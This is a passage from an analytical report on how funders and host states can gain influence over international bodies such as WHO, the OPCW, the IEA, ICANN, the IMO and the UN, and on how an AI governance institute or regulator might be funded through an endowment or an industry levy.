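The charity's gift policy barred only tobacco and firearms makers, so producers of alcohol and sugary drinks could still give. Maani and colleagues do not claim that any donor bought a decision. But outsiders cannot check whether a decision favoured a donor if they don't know who the donor is, so anonymous gifts, even small ones, are a poor remedy for dependence.

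### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (2026) puts the resulting funding gap at $600 million. American contributions had been unsteady over the previous decade, ranging from $163 million to $816 million a year.

WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. That was 21 percent below the plan but about 14 percent below the previous two-year budget, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal*. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 people had left the staff by March 2026 and that WHO had abolished about half of their posts. The reserve for starting work on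 new outbreaks had fallen below $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

A reform that members had begun in 2022 limited the damage. They agreed that year to raise dues in steps until these covered half of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a first increase of 20 percent in 2023 and a second in May 2025, four months after Trump's order. Mishra reports in *Global health systems ‘at risk’ as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, told the Executive Board in early 2026 that WHO would be "in a far worse situation" without the increases. By then WHO had secured about 85 percent of its base budget. Tedros expected the rest to be hard to raise, and he too warned of "pockets of poverty", including in emergency preparedness and antibiotic resistance.

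Two 20 percent increases in members' dues brought in much less than the 44 percent they should have added, because the United States, the largest payer, had left. The other members did not take over the American share. WHO calculated the dues for 2026 on what it called the "78% model", and Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* gives the year's total as $692.9 million with the United States and $537.4 million, or 78 percent of that, without it. Over two years, dues without the United States come to about $1.07 billion, about 12 percent more than before the increases.

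That is roughly 26 percent of the reduced base budget. It would have been 20 percent of the budget WHO first planned, so some of the progress toward the 50 percent target came from cutting the budget. If the budget stays at $4.2 billion, dues must nearly double again to reach the target. That would take three more increases of 25 percent, and *WHO Director-General's opening remarks* (2026) lists votes in 2027, 2029 and 2031. But each vote sets dues for the following two-year budget, so the 2031 vote would come too late for 2030–31. To meet the target in that budget, the 2027 and 2029 votes would each have to raise dues by about 40 percent.

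Members also have to pay their dues. WHO collected only about 70 percent of its dues for 2025, leaving $184 million unpaid. The United States owed about three quarters of that, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*, but 46 other members were also behind. In May 2026 members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues for 2024–25 remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The suspension is a weak penalty because the United States says it has already left WHO.

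### China and the next vote

China now pays the largest dues of any member, but its voluntary contributions were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Dues carry no conditions, so China cannot use them to choose WHO's projects as the United States did with earmarked grants.

China has been reluctant to pay more. Health Policy Watch reported that it had signalled it might oppose the 2025 increase. At the assembly that May, China's vice-premier promised an additional $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later there was no public record of any payment, according to an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk that draws on foreign press reports (林, 2026). China had also put forward a candidate, Song Li, to succeed Tedros.

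In November 2026 seven candidates for the post appeared at a first public forum in Geneva, and International Health Policies expected the field to shrink to three in January (*IHP news 907*, 2026). WHO was still short of money. It had spent $3.4 billion in 2025 and taken in $3.1 billion, and the Center for Global Development warned of further cuts and less flexible funding in *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*. The secretariat had planned to present the next increase in dues to WHO's regional committees that autumn, before a formal vote in May 2027. As the largest payer, China would bear the largest share of the increase.

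## What can a major funder get by threatening to leave?

When the United States left WHO in January 2026, it gave up its say in WHO's decisions. A funder that only threatens to leave keeps its seat and vote while the other members decide whether to give way. American pressure of this kind forced out the head of a weapons inspectorate in 2002. A similar threat at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, failed completely.

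### When a threat is worth believing

A funder that leaves saves its dues, but it loses the body's services and its say over them, and a rival may fill the gap. Suppose a funder pays $14 million a year for services worth $18 million to it. Leaving would make it $4 million a year worse off, so other members might reasonably treat its threat as a bluff. They have more reason to believe the threat if the funder can get the same services elsewhere, or if its leaders would gain at home by leaving. In *Domestic Politics and International Organizations*, Bowen, Broz and Schneider (2025) model membership as a choice made by whichever coalition of citizens controls a country's policy. On that view, the coalition can gain from a withdrawal that harms the country as a whole.

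The concession would cost the other members *k*, the funder's departure would cost them *L*, and they estimate the chance that it will leave if they refuse at *p*. They do better to give way whenever *k* is less than *pL*. If the concession would cost them $3 million and the departure $20 million, they do better to give way when the chance of departure is above 15 percent. A threat that is probably a bluff can therefore succeed if the demand is small compared with the loss.

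The funder can repeat the threat after each concession. Seven concessions of $3 million each cost more than the departure they were meant to prevent, although each one looked sensible at the time. The funder could gradually capture a body this way without its members ever making a decision they would call a surrender.

Threats are also hard to count, because a state that threatens successfully doesn't withdraw. Bowen and colleagues cite a dataset by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, which records nearly 200 withdrawals from international organizations between 1945 and 2014, or about three a year. It covers only states that legally ended their membership, so it omits those that stopped paying without leaving or got what they wanted by threatening to leave. Withdrawals are not always final, either. Bowen and colleagues note that the United States reversed some of its recent ones.

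### José Bustani and the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000, a year before his term was due to end, the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, which should have kept him in office until May 2005. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has an Administrative Tribunal that hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes what happened next.

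On 28 February 2002 the American representative told Bustani of his government's complaints and asked him to resign, but he stayed. On 21 March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell well short of the required two thirds of the whole Council. The United States then asked for a special session of all member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

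In both votes, more than two fifths of the states taking part abstained. The motion in the Council needed two thirds of all the members, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against and saved Bustani. They did not have that effect in the full conference, where 48 votes were enough to remove him although they came from fewer than half of the states present. A government that disliked the dismissal but did not want to quarrel with Washington could abstain both times, but its second abstention helped to remove him.

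The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, damaging staff morale, negligence and betraying the members' trust. The OPCW's lawyers later added that some members had doubted his management even when they renewed his term, and had agreed only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been enough to find one, since the members found his successor in two months. Outside the tribunal, he has long maintained that the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war.

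Bustani told the tribunal that the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, had threatened to withhold its money if he remained. The judges found that the conference had "felt bound" to end his appointment at the insistent request of the United States, and that its stated reasons were "extremely vague". They did not rule on the alleged threat or on anyone's motives.

The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and so beyond the tribunal's reach. The tribunal disagreed in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, whatever the politics behind it and however senior the organ that takes it. A fixed term protects the independence of an organization's head, and it could not do so if the members were free to end it whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the official had been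 able to defend himself before an independent body. Bustani had no such hearing, so the tribunal set the decision aside.

The ruling could do little to undo the damage. Bustani did not ask for his job back. He received his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he meant to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The OPCW had to pay, so the expense fell on all its members rather than on the state that had demanded the dismissal alone. The head of another inspectorate would probably learn more from the speed of the affair, which took less than eight weeks from the first request to resign to the dismissal.

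The case is not clear proof of capture, because the members used a formal vote and some of the 48 may have agreed with the complaints about management. But if Bustani was right about the money, part of the pressure came from outside the rules. The pressure also fell on the official whose independence matters most to an inspectorate.

### UNESCO calls the bluff, and it is not a bluff

The American threat to stop funding UNESCO was highly credible because it was written into law. Congress had passed two acts, in 1990 and 1994, that together barred the United States from funding any UN body that admitted Palestine as a member state. The United States was then paying 22 percent of UNESCO's dues. In October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine anyway, by 107 votes to 14.

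The United States stopped paying UNESCO as soon as it admitted Palestine in 2011. The United States lost its vote in 2013, left at the end of 2018 and came back in 2023, when it promised to pay its arrears. Palestine remained a member throughout. American officials justified the return partly by saying they were worried that China had gained influence in their absence. The Trump administration has since announced another withdrawal, due to take effect at the end of December 2026.

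The threat to stop paying was credible, but it failed because most members cared more about admitting Palestine than about the lost dues. The law also prevented American diplomats from offering to keep paying in return for a smaller concession. Once the payments had stopped, the United States had little left to threaten except leaving.

### The International Energy Agency's scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA), based in Paris, has 32 members. The United States helped found it after the 1973 Arab oil embargo to protect oil supplies. Governments and investors rely on its annual *World Energy Outlook*, which describes several possible futures without calling any of them a forecast. Until 2020 one of these was a Current Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments adopt no new energy or climate measures. The agency had called such a future "difficult to imagine", and it dropped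 the scenario that year. Campaigners had complained that the scenario understated the growth of renewable energy, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025).

The main remaining scenario, the Stated Policies Scenario, also counts measures that governments have firmly planned. It showed demand for oil, gas and coal peaking within the decade. American Republicans objected that many of these plans would never be carried out. Senator John Barrasso made their case in a December 2024 report for the Senate Energy Committee. He argued that the IEA existed to provide policy-neutral analysis, and that since 2020 its leaders had given more weight to an unachievable net-zero emissions goal.

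*Trump officials pressure world's top energy agency to drop climate mission* (Mathiesen, Schonhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Trump returned to office, his officials used closed meetings to press the IEA to stop promoting clean power and net zero, and that European officials resisted. *Trump team pushes for ouster of top IEA official* (Dabbs and Schonhardt, 2025) quotes insiders who said the administration also wanted to replace the agency's second-in-command, Mary Warlick, a retired American diplomat. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the threat explicit in an interview, saying "We will reform the way the IEA operates or we will withdraw" (Rigzone, *USA Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green Leaning Energy Forecasts*). The following week, a House of Representatives committee voted to end American funding for the agency.

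IENE's *House Republicans Move to Pull Funding for International Energy Agency* (2025) puts the US contribution at about $6 million a year, or 14 percent of the agency's budget, though a Reuters report of September 2026 put the share at around a quarter. The other 31 members could have replaced $6 million for less than $200,000 each on average, but they could not have replaced the world's largest oil producer in an agency that exists to coordinate the response when oil supplies fail.

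The United States also stood to lose by leaving. When the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies in 2026, it needed the IEA to organize a joint release of oil stocks. Bob McNally, a former adviser to George W. Bush and a critic of the agency's forecasts, said "we would have regretted walking away", according to E&E News' *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis*. The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025 at that point, though the energy department said it was processing payments and that some of the debt dated from the Biden administration. CNBC reported that Wright said he would rather stay, because China might come to dominate the agency if the United States left.

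By August 2025 the IEA had promised to restore the Current Policies Scenario, and it did so in that November's outlook. In this scenario oil demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050, whereas under stated policies it peaks at about 102 million around 2030. Expected warming by 2100 is 2.9°C, compared with 2.5°C under stated policies. The restored scenario came first in the report. The agency kept its net-zero scenario but mentioned it less often than before, according to a count by Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

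Evans and Nam attribute the scenario's return to heavy American pressure. The IEA denies this. It told the Financial Times that the outlook had become more uncertain and that all its member governments had expressed interest in seeing several scenarios. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, also cited political and economic uncertainty, according to Energy Connects' *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy*. Wright credited Birol with the change and asked for more.

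Given the timing, the pressure probably played some part, but the agency also had some good reasons for adding the scenario. A future in which governments stop adding climate policies was easier to imagine in 2025, when the United States was dismantling its own, than in 2020. Adding a scenario is also consistent with the IEA's mandate, since readers can still consult the others. On the evidence so far, the United States has influenced the agency but not captured it. Deleting the net-zero scenario would be more serious, because the IEA would be pleasing one member by removing analysis that most members want.

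At a meeting of energy ministers in February 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave the International Energy Agency (IEA) about a year to abandon net zero or lose the United States, as AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026) reports. For the first time since 2017, the ministers failed to agree on a communiqué, and the Dutch chair issued her own summary. Giordano (2026), in *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities*, read the summary as an American victory because climate change was not among the listed priorities. The summary itself (IEA, 2026) is more mixed. None of its headings is about climate, but under "Energy Security" it records that a "large majority" of ministers stressed the transition to net zero. The same paragraph calls for the agency to keep tracking that transition, in line with its current focus.

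The threat has not yet got Wright the rest of what he wants. He repeated it in September 2026, as reported in Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). Two months later, the agency's next outlook still had the net-zero scenario among its three main ones, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*. Wright's deadline falls in early 2027. Birol's term as executive director ends the same year, and the United States says it is undecided about who should lead the agency next.

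## Does earning its own income protect a body?

A member that stops paying its dues can seriously harm only a body that depends on dues. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets most of its income from the fees it charges inventors to seek patents in many countries with one application. IP-Watch (2017) reported that these fees made up 76.7 percent of income in WIPO's draft budget for 2018 and 2019, while members' dues made up only 3.8 percent. The director general even proposed cutting the dues by 10 percent to help governments that were short of money.

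WIPO's members can therefore refuse a large payer's demands without risking much income. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* reports that the United States recently asked them to remove all references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals from the budget for 2026 and 2027, and that they kept the references. This was a small demand, though. If the United States left the patent treaty, WIPO would lose far more than dues, because American companies are among the heaviest users of the filing system. Fee income also varies with the number of applications. Ukraine's intellectual property office, NIPO, describes WIPO as planning for 2026 and 2027 amid falling revenue and fewer applications.

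### Who can cut off the money

Other bodies get their income from investments, industry fees or a single large gift. In each case, someone can reduce that income, or at least withhold it at the start.

| Source of income | Example | Who can reduce it | Whom the body has to keep content |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fees | WIPO | Applicants who file elsewhere; members, who set the fees | Patent applicants and their home countries |
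| Financial income | Bank for International Settlements, World Bank | Depositors who leave; shareholders who refuse new capital | Central banks; large shareholders |
| Industry fees | ICANN (internet domain names) | Companies that sell fewer names or bargain for lower fees | The largest sellers of names |
| Contractor fees | International Seabed Authority (deep-sea mining) | Companies that give up their contracts | Mining companies and the states that sponsor them |
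| Dues scaled to activity | International Maritime Organization | States that withhold their dues | States with large fleets |
| Endowment | Meta's Oversight Board (content decisions) | Nobody, until the money runs out | The donor, before it gives and if the body needs more |

The Bank for International Settlements, in Basel, takes deposits from central banks and earns a profit by investing them. Central banks also own and govern it, so its customers and members want much the same things. The World Bank borrows on the bond markets and lends at a slightly higher rate, which pays for its staff. But it cannot expand its lending much without new capital from its members, and its fund for the poorest countries needs fresh donations every three years. Its own income gave it little protection during talks on a capital increase, when its staff altered China's place in the Doing Business ranking.

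### ICANN and the company that runs .com

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit organization in California that coordinates the internet's domain names. A registry is the wholesaler that runs an ending such as .com, and registrars are the retailers that sell names to the public. Both pay ICANN fixed fees, plus a charge each time someone registers, renews or transfers a name for a year. The standard charge is now 25.75 cents for the registry and 20 cents for the registrar. For the year to June 2026, ICANN (2025) budgeted for $149.8 million, including $102 million from these charges. Registries and registrars would provide all but $5.1 million of the total. The technology news site BTW Media puts the next year's budget at $165.1 million, with 98.1 percent from the same companies.

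Verisign, which runs .com, pays ICANN far more than any of the other companies. It paid $49 million in the 2022 financial year, just under a third of ICANN's revenue, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half*. GoDaddy, the largest registrar, paid $11.2 million.

Registrars vote each year on some of their own fees, which came to $46.4 million in the 2026 budget, or 31 percent of the total. Approval needs a majority of the votes cast, from registrars that together paid at least half of the previous year's fees. NicNames' *ICANN Registrars Approve FY26 Registrar-Level Fees Following Majority Vote* (2025) reports that only 99 of 2,447 registrars took part, so the decision lies with a few large companies. Their power is limited because, if registrars reject the fees, the registries must pay instead and may pass the cost on to them. The registrars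 approved the fees again in July 2026, according to Fessenden's (2026) letter to them.

The contracts make a great difference. Registries for country endings such as .uk pay ICANN only what they choose. In the last year with published figures, only 109 of them paid anything, for a total of $2.1 million. Domain Incite reports that British, Israeli and Russian registries had cut or ended their payments. ICANN also holds a reserve of $184 million, enough to run its ordinary operations for more than a year, so even Verisign could not quickly shut ICANN down by refusing to pay.

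The price of .com names is the best place to look for Verisign's influence. In March 2020 ICANN changed the .com contract, letting Verisign raise its maximum price. In a separate letter signed at the same time, Verisign promised ICANN $20 million over five years for work on domain name system security. There were about 145 million .com names, so each extra dollar on the price could bring Verisign up to $145 million a year, compared with the $4 million a year it promised ICANN.

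ICANN (2020) replied to critics that it was not a price regulator and had long left .com prices to the American government. Verisign told investors that the amendment and the letter fulfilled an earlier promise to negotiate, partly to keep the contract consistent with the company's agreement with the US Department of Commerce. The department had loosened its own price limit in 2018. That makes it hard to show that ICANN would have refused without the money, which was less than 3 percent of its income. The deal still looks bad, because a body that gets nearly a third of its revenue from one company should not take an extra payment from that company while changing the terms on which it makes its profits. But the capture test's questions about mandate and leverage remain open.

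BTW Media argues that this kind of dependence shapes what an organization focuses on but doesn't prove that the payers control it. ICANN's work on numerical internet addresses supports this distinction, because the people who wrote the agreements deliberately kept authority separate from payment. The five regional registries that hand out these addresses give ICANN $0.8 million a year, less than 0.5% of its income. Yet a global address policy can pass only if all five regions agree, and the registries choose who takes over the work if their service contract with ICANN ends.

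ICANN also has its own interest in selling more names. In *Happy new year expected for domain industry, says ICANN*, Murphy (2026) reported that strong sales had raised ICANN's expected income for the year to $161.4 million, $11.6 million over budget. ICANN earns as much from a name registered by a fraudster as from any other, but this gives it only a weak reason to tolerate fraud. If it had a million fraudulent names removed, it would lose about $460,000 a year at the standard rates, or 0.3 percent of its budget.

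### Ship registries and the maritime organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency in London that sets safety and pollution rules for ships. Its members' dues depend on the size of their economies and fleets, according to Lloyd's List. Shipowners can register a ship in a country they have no other connection to, and a few small countries have built up huge fleets by registering foreign-owned ships. In January 2025, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up 46.5 percent of the world's shipping capacity, according to UN figures in Marina Civil's *UNCTAD*. Liberia's dues for that year were £5.5 million, about 15 percent of the IMO's £37.5 million total, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*.

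If a shipowner dislikes Liberia's position on a new rule, it can move its ships to another flag, and Liberia loses the registration fees. Liberia therefore has reason to listen to shipowners, and the IMO has reason to listen to Liberia. But the IMO does not lose money when a ship changes flag, because its members first approve a total and then divide it among themselves. For 2026 they are to contribute £38.1 million toward a budget of £43.4 million, Marine Link reports. Members can reduce that income only by refusing to pay, and a member that refuses risks losing its vote.

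The anti-corruption group Transparency International has criticized the influence of ship registries and industry on the IMO. Its *IMO Governance Report* (2018) found that ten states paid 64 percent of all contributions in 2016, and that eight of the ten sat on the elected Council. The group noted that paying does not necessarily bring a seat or influence, but complained that the IMO had no way to assure the public that these states were not buying influence.

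Many of the states that pay large dues to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) also sit on its Council, but this is poor evidence that their money won them the seats. The Council reserves ten seats for the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping, and Marine Link's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025) lists Liberia and Panama in that group. A large fleet both raises a state's dues and strengthens its claim to one of these seats, so large payers would tend to hold them even if money had no effect. Liberia's maritime authority did, however, present the country's dues as a reason to re-elect it.

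The long dispute over shipping emissions is a better test, and it suggests that the largest payers are not very powerful. In January 2025 Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands joined a group of 47 countries that proposed charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions (Wilson 2025, *Coalition of 47 nations propose an IMO-mandated flat fuel levy*). The main shipowners' association also supported the idea. Members agreed on a carbon-pricing system that spring, but in October a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption. Washington had threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions, and Liberia sided with the United States.

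In April 2026 Liberia, supported by Panama and Argentina, proposed an alternative (The Maritime Executive, *Liberia Tables a Pragmatic Net Zero Proposal for the IMO*, 2026). In early December members approved a text that weakens the measures agreed in 2025 (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026) and again put off the final decision (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). The United States was not among the IMO's ten largest payers in 2016. Its power over the IMO came from what it could do to other members outside the organization, so no funding method would have removed it.

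### The Seabed Authority and the miners

The International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica, decides who may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters and must also protect the marine environment there. A company or state that wants to explore a site pays $500,000 for the Authority to process its application, then a yearly charge. Members' dues still cover most of the running costs, but under the founding agreements members pay only until the Authority has enough other income. The obvious source is a share of the proceeds from mining. The Authority can therefore become financially independent of its members only if it allows the industry it regulates to start mining.

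In 2022 The New York Times reported that the Authority's staff had given executives of a mining company, later part of The Metals Company of Canada, data that identified some of the most valuable areas, including some in zones that the treaty reserves for developing countries. The Authority denied wrongdoing and said it had handled the data lawfully. It has a reasonable argument, since a developing country cannot sensibly apply for a reserved zone without knowing what is there, and such countries usually work with a foreign company. The argument is weaker if the company got the data before it looked for a country to sponsor it.

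The following year, a German minister accused the Authority's secretary-general, Michael Lodge, of taking sides against governments that wanted to slow the approval of mining. Lodge rejected the accusation. In August 2024 the members voted 79 to 34 to replace him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer.

Contractors' fees are too small to explain much of this. A regulator whose main purpose is to start a new industry spends most of its time with the few companies that want to enter it, and would probably grow close to them even if they paid nothing. The companies can also apply elsewhere, which Stone would call structural power. In April 2025 The Metals Company applied to the United States, which has never joined the treaty, for permission to mine in international waters under American law.

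### An endowment for research on AI

An endowment seems to protect a body from its donors, because they pay once and then have no further funding to withhold. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) proposes an institute of about fourteen resident scholars to study whether and how governments should control the development of AI. Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. He wants AI companies to provide an irrevocable endowment of $250 million, which would pay out about $12 million a year. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. Trustees would serve staggered terms, so that nobody could replace them all at once.

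The calculation is slightly optimistic. The institute could spend $12 million a year from $250 million forever only if the investments earned 4.8 percent above inflation. At 4 percent the money would last about 46 years, and at 3 percent about 33. That is long enough for most purposes, provided the companies don't give their own shares, which would make the institute's income depend on the success of the industry it was studying.

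Wallsten's plan is weakest at the start, because the institute would open before it had the endowment that he says cuts the link between funder and institute "from day one". Two or three AI companies and one or two foundations would first pay for a board, a director and four or five scholars. The institute would then use its early research over about two years to persuade donors to provide the rest of the money. During those two years it would choose its first questions and staff while asking AI companies for a quarter of a billion dollars. Wallsten cites research showing that founders have the most influence over an institution when they create it. It would be safer to put the whole sum in the trust before hiring the first scholar, and to let people outside the companies choose the trustees.

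Even a body with a full endowment can run short of money, and each time it does, it has to go back to its donor. Meta set up its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, with an irrevocable trust of $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. A body also depends on its host. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the long-term risks of AI, in 2024, and Wallsten notes that neither poor work nor a lack of funds was the reason. He concludes that a new institute should not belong to a university.

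An irrevocable endowment also protects an institute that has stopped being useful. Wallsten wants outside reviewers to judge the institute's work, and says the founders should revise or abandon the design if the institute has influenced no decision after five years. But by then the donors could not withdraw the money, and the trustees would have to vote to end their own institute.

These risks are acceptable for a small research institute, and the proposal is good if the money comes first. Wallsten's institute would publish analysis and not need access to anyone's models, whereas an inspectorate needs access, has power over the companies it inspects, and costs much more. At the same rate of spending, a body that cost $300 million a year would need an endowment of $6.25 billion.

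### A levy on chips or training runs

Charging the AI industry is the cheaper way to raise $300 million a year. The IOPC Funds (2025), which compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, are a precedent. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into the funds, and their governments report how much each received. The levy set in November 2025 was £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025). Most of it was for compensation claims.

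An AI body could charge a fee on sales of advanced chips or on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, and the market has grown a great deal since, so this example assumes annual sales of $300 billion for all makers. It also assumes 40 large training runs a year at an average cost of $200 million. Developers seldom publish these costs, so the $200 million average is only an illustration.

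| What the body charges for | Yearly value | Rate | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | $300 billion | 0.1% | $300 million |
| Advanced chips | $300 billion | 0.5% | $1.5 billion |
| Large training runs | $8 billion | 1% | $80 million |
| Large training runs | $8 billion | 3.75% | $300 million |

At 0.1 percent, the levy on a $30,000 chip would be $30, which no buyer would notice. The training levy needs a much higher rate to raise the same amount, and it creates a worse conflict of interest. Suppose the body costs $300 million a year, gets all its income from the training levy, and can forbid runs it considers unsafe. If it refuses to allow a $1 billion run, it loses $37.5 million, an eighth of its budget. By comparison, ICANN would lose 0.3 percent of its budget by removing a million fraudulent names. If the world agreed to pause all large runs, the body would have no income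 when it most needed inspectors.

A body funded by a chip levy loses almost no income when it refuses a training run, because the developer has already paid for the chips. But the body has a conflict of interest again if it must also limit the number of chips. An agreement that halved sales would halve its income to $150 million. The simplest rule is to charge for something the body has no power to restrict, but a body with broad powers over AI might be able to restrict everything it could charge for.

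The IMO's method is a partial remedy. Members would fix the budget at $300 million and divide it among chip makers in proportion to their sales. If sales halved, the rate would double to 0.2 percent and the income would stay the same. But if sales stopped, somebody else would have to pay. One of the oil spill funds already handles a similar problem by treating every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil a year and making the state pay for whatever its companies do not cover.

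The body could still depend on one dominant payer. If one company made 80 percent of the chips, it would owe $240 million a year, and if it refused to pay, the other companies' bills would have to rise fivefold to cover the gap. Only its home government could force it to pay, and that government could also suspend the levy. A reserve equal to one year's costs would replace the company's payments for 15 months.

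## What power does a host state have?

Even a body with its own income has to work on some state's territory, and that state controls the border, the power supply and the police. Most international organizations therefore negotiate a headquarters agreement with their host. ICANN, a private corporation under California law, is an exception. The agreement that the UN and the United States signed in June 1947 has been the subject of more public disputes than any other.

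### What the 1947 agreement grants

The UN occupies a small district in Manhattan. The agreement and a 1946 general convention on the UN's immunities divide control over the district roughly as follows.

| Matter | What the UN has | What the United States keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | American officials may enter only with the Secretary-General's consent | Everything outside the gates |
| Law and courts | Immunity from lawsuits, and regulations that override conflicting American law in the district | American law and courts in other respects |
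| Utilities | The same priority as essential American government agencies | The supply itself |
| Tax | Exemption from direct taxes | Income tax on American staff |
| Policing | Its own guards inside | The police who protect the district from outside |
| Entry | A right of passage for delegates, staff and guests | The consulates that issue visas |

Everything in the middle column is a promise by the host. If the host broke one, the UN would have no police or power station of its own to fall back on, and neither would a body whose premises held AI hardware worth seizing. In practice, the disputes have mostly been about entry.

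Section 11 bars American authorities from imposing "any impediments to transit" to or from the district on delegates, UN officials, accredited journalists or people whom the UN invites on official business. Section 12 applies this rule regardless of relations between the governments concerned. Section 13 requires the United States to grant any visas these people need free of charge and "as promptly as possible". The United States may expel someone who abuses the privilege of residence through activities outside their official work. It also keeps full control over all other entry to the country.

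Under Section 21 of the UN Headquarters Agreement, a dispute that can't be settled by negotiation goes to three arbitrators. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. Either side may also ask the General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The procedure is weak because it needs the host's cooperation from the start.

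### The security reservation

Congress approved the agreement in 1947 through Public Law 357, but added a condition in section 6. According to the text quoted by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, nothing in the agreement may weaken the right of the United States "to safeguard its own security". The section also preserves American control over the entry of foreigners to any territory "other than the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity".

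The United States has read this as permission to refuse a visa to anyone it considers dangerous. The UN reads it as allowing the host to confine a suspect visitor to the area around the headquarters, but not to keep the visitor out.

The United States was genuinely worried about espionage. In 1946, US naval intelligence warned that some countries' diplomatic offices in the United States had already served as bases for espionage, and that UN envoys and their staffs would have immunity too (ONI, 1946). State Department files from the following years record that the United States refused a visa to a Czech delegate named Stary on the basis of section 6. In reply, the Secretary-General questioned whether the section had ever been a valid reservation to the agreement.

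In United Nations (1953), the UN's lawyers said they could not accept that the host could deny access on security grounds, because it could then cancel any other right in the agreement on the same grounds. They were willing, however, to help control people whose visas confined them to the headquarters area. The State Department preferred not to argue the point. In *Implementation of the Headquarters Agreement and Section 6 Reservation*, Lourie (1953) advised the American ambassador to reach a practical arrangement with Hammarskjöld instead. Neither side gave up its interpretation of the agreement, so each new refusal reopens the dispute.

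### Loyalty screening in the 1950s

At the same time, the United States was using its position to influence whom the UN employed. From 1949 the State Department secretly told Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, which American staff and applicants it suspected of communism. In 1952 a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee summoned American staff in New York and asked about their politics. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

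Three lawyers, from the United States, Britain and Belgium, advised UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie to dismiss staff who refused to answer questions about espionage or subversion against the host country, and he dismissed a number of them. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all Americans who worked for the UN or applied to, and directed that the results go to the Secretary-General. Lie also let the FBI fingerprint and question staff inside the headquarters. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, stopped this in his first year in office.

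The UN's staff tribunal found for 11 of the dismissed Americans in 1953 and awarded them a total of about $180,000. The United States opposed paying. The Assembly asked the World Court whether it could refuse to pay, and in July 1954 the court advised that it could not. The staff were paid, but the screening continued until 1986, when a federal court in Pennsylvania held it unconstitutional.

This comes closer to capture than anything else the United States has done as host. UN staff kept or lost their jobs according to one government's suspicions, despite Article 100 of the UN Charter. Lie's defenders could reply that no host should have to tolerate spies, and that the UN might have lost its headquarters in an open fight with Congress. Those arguments would justify dismissing people for spying, but hardly for declining to testify.

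The United States could also put pressure on its citizens working elsewhere, so not all of this power came from being the host. Americans at UNESCO in Paris lost their posts after refusing to appear before the loyalty board, and four of them won their cases at the ILO's tribunal. But the FBI could hardly have operated from the Paris building, and a New York grand jury had much less power over staff there.

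### The attempt to close the Palestinian mission

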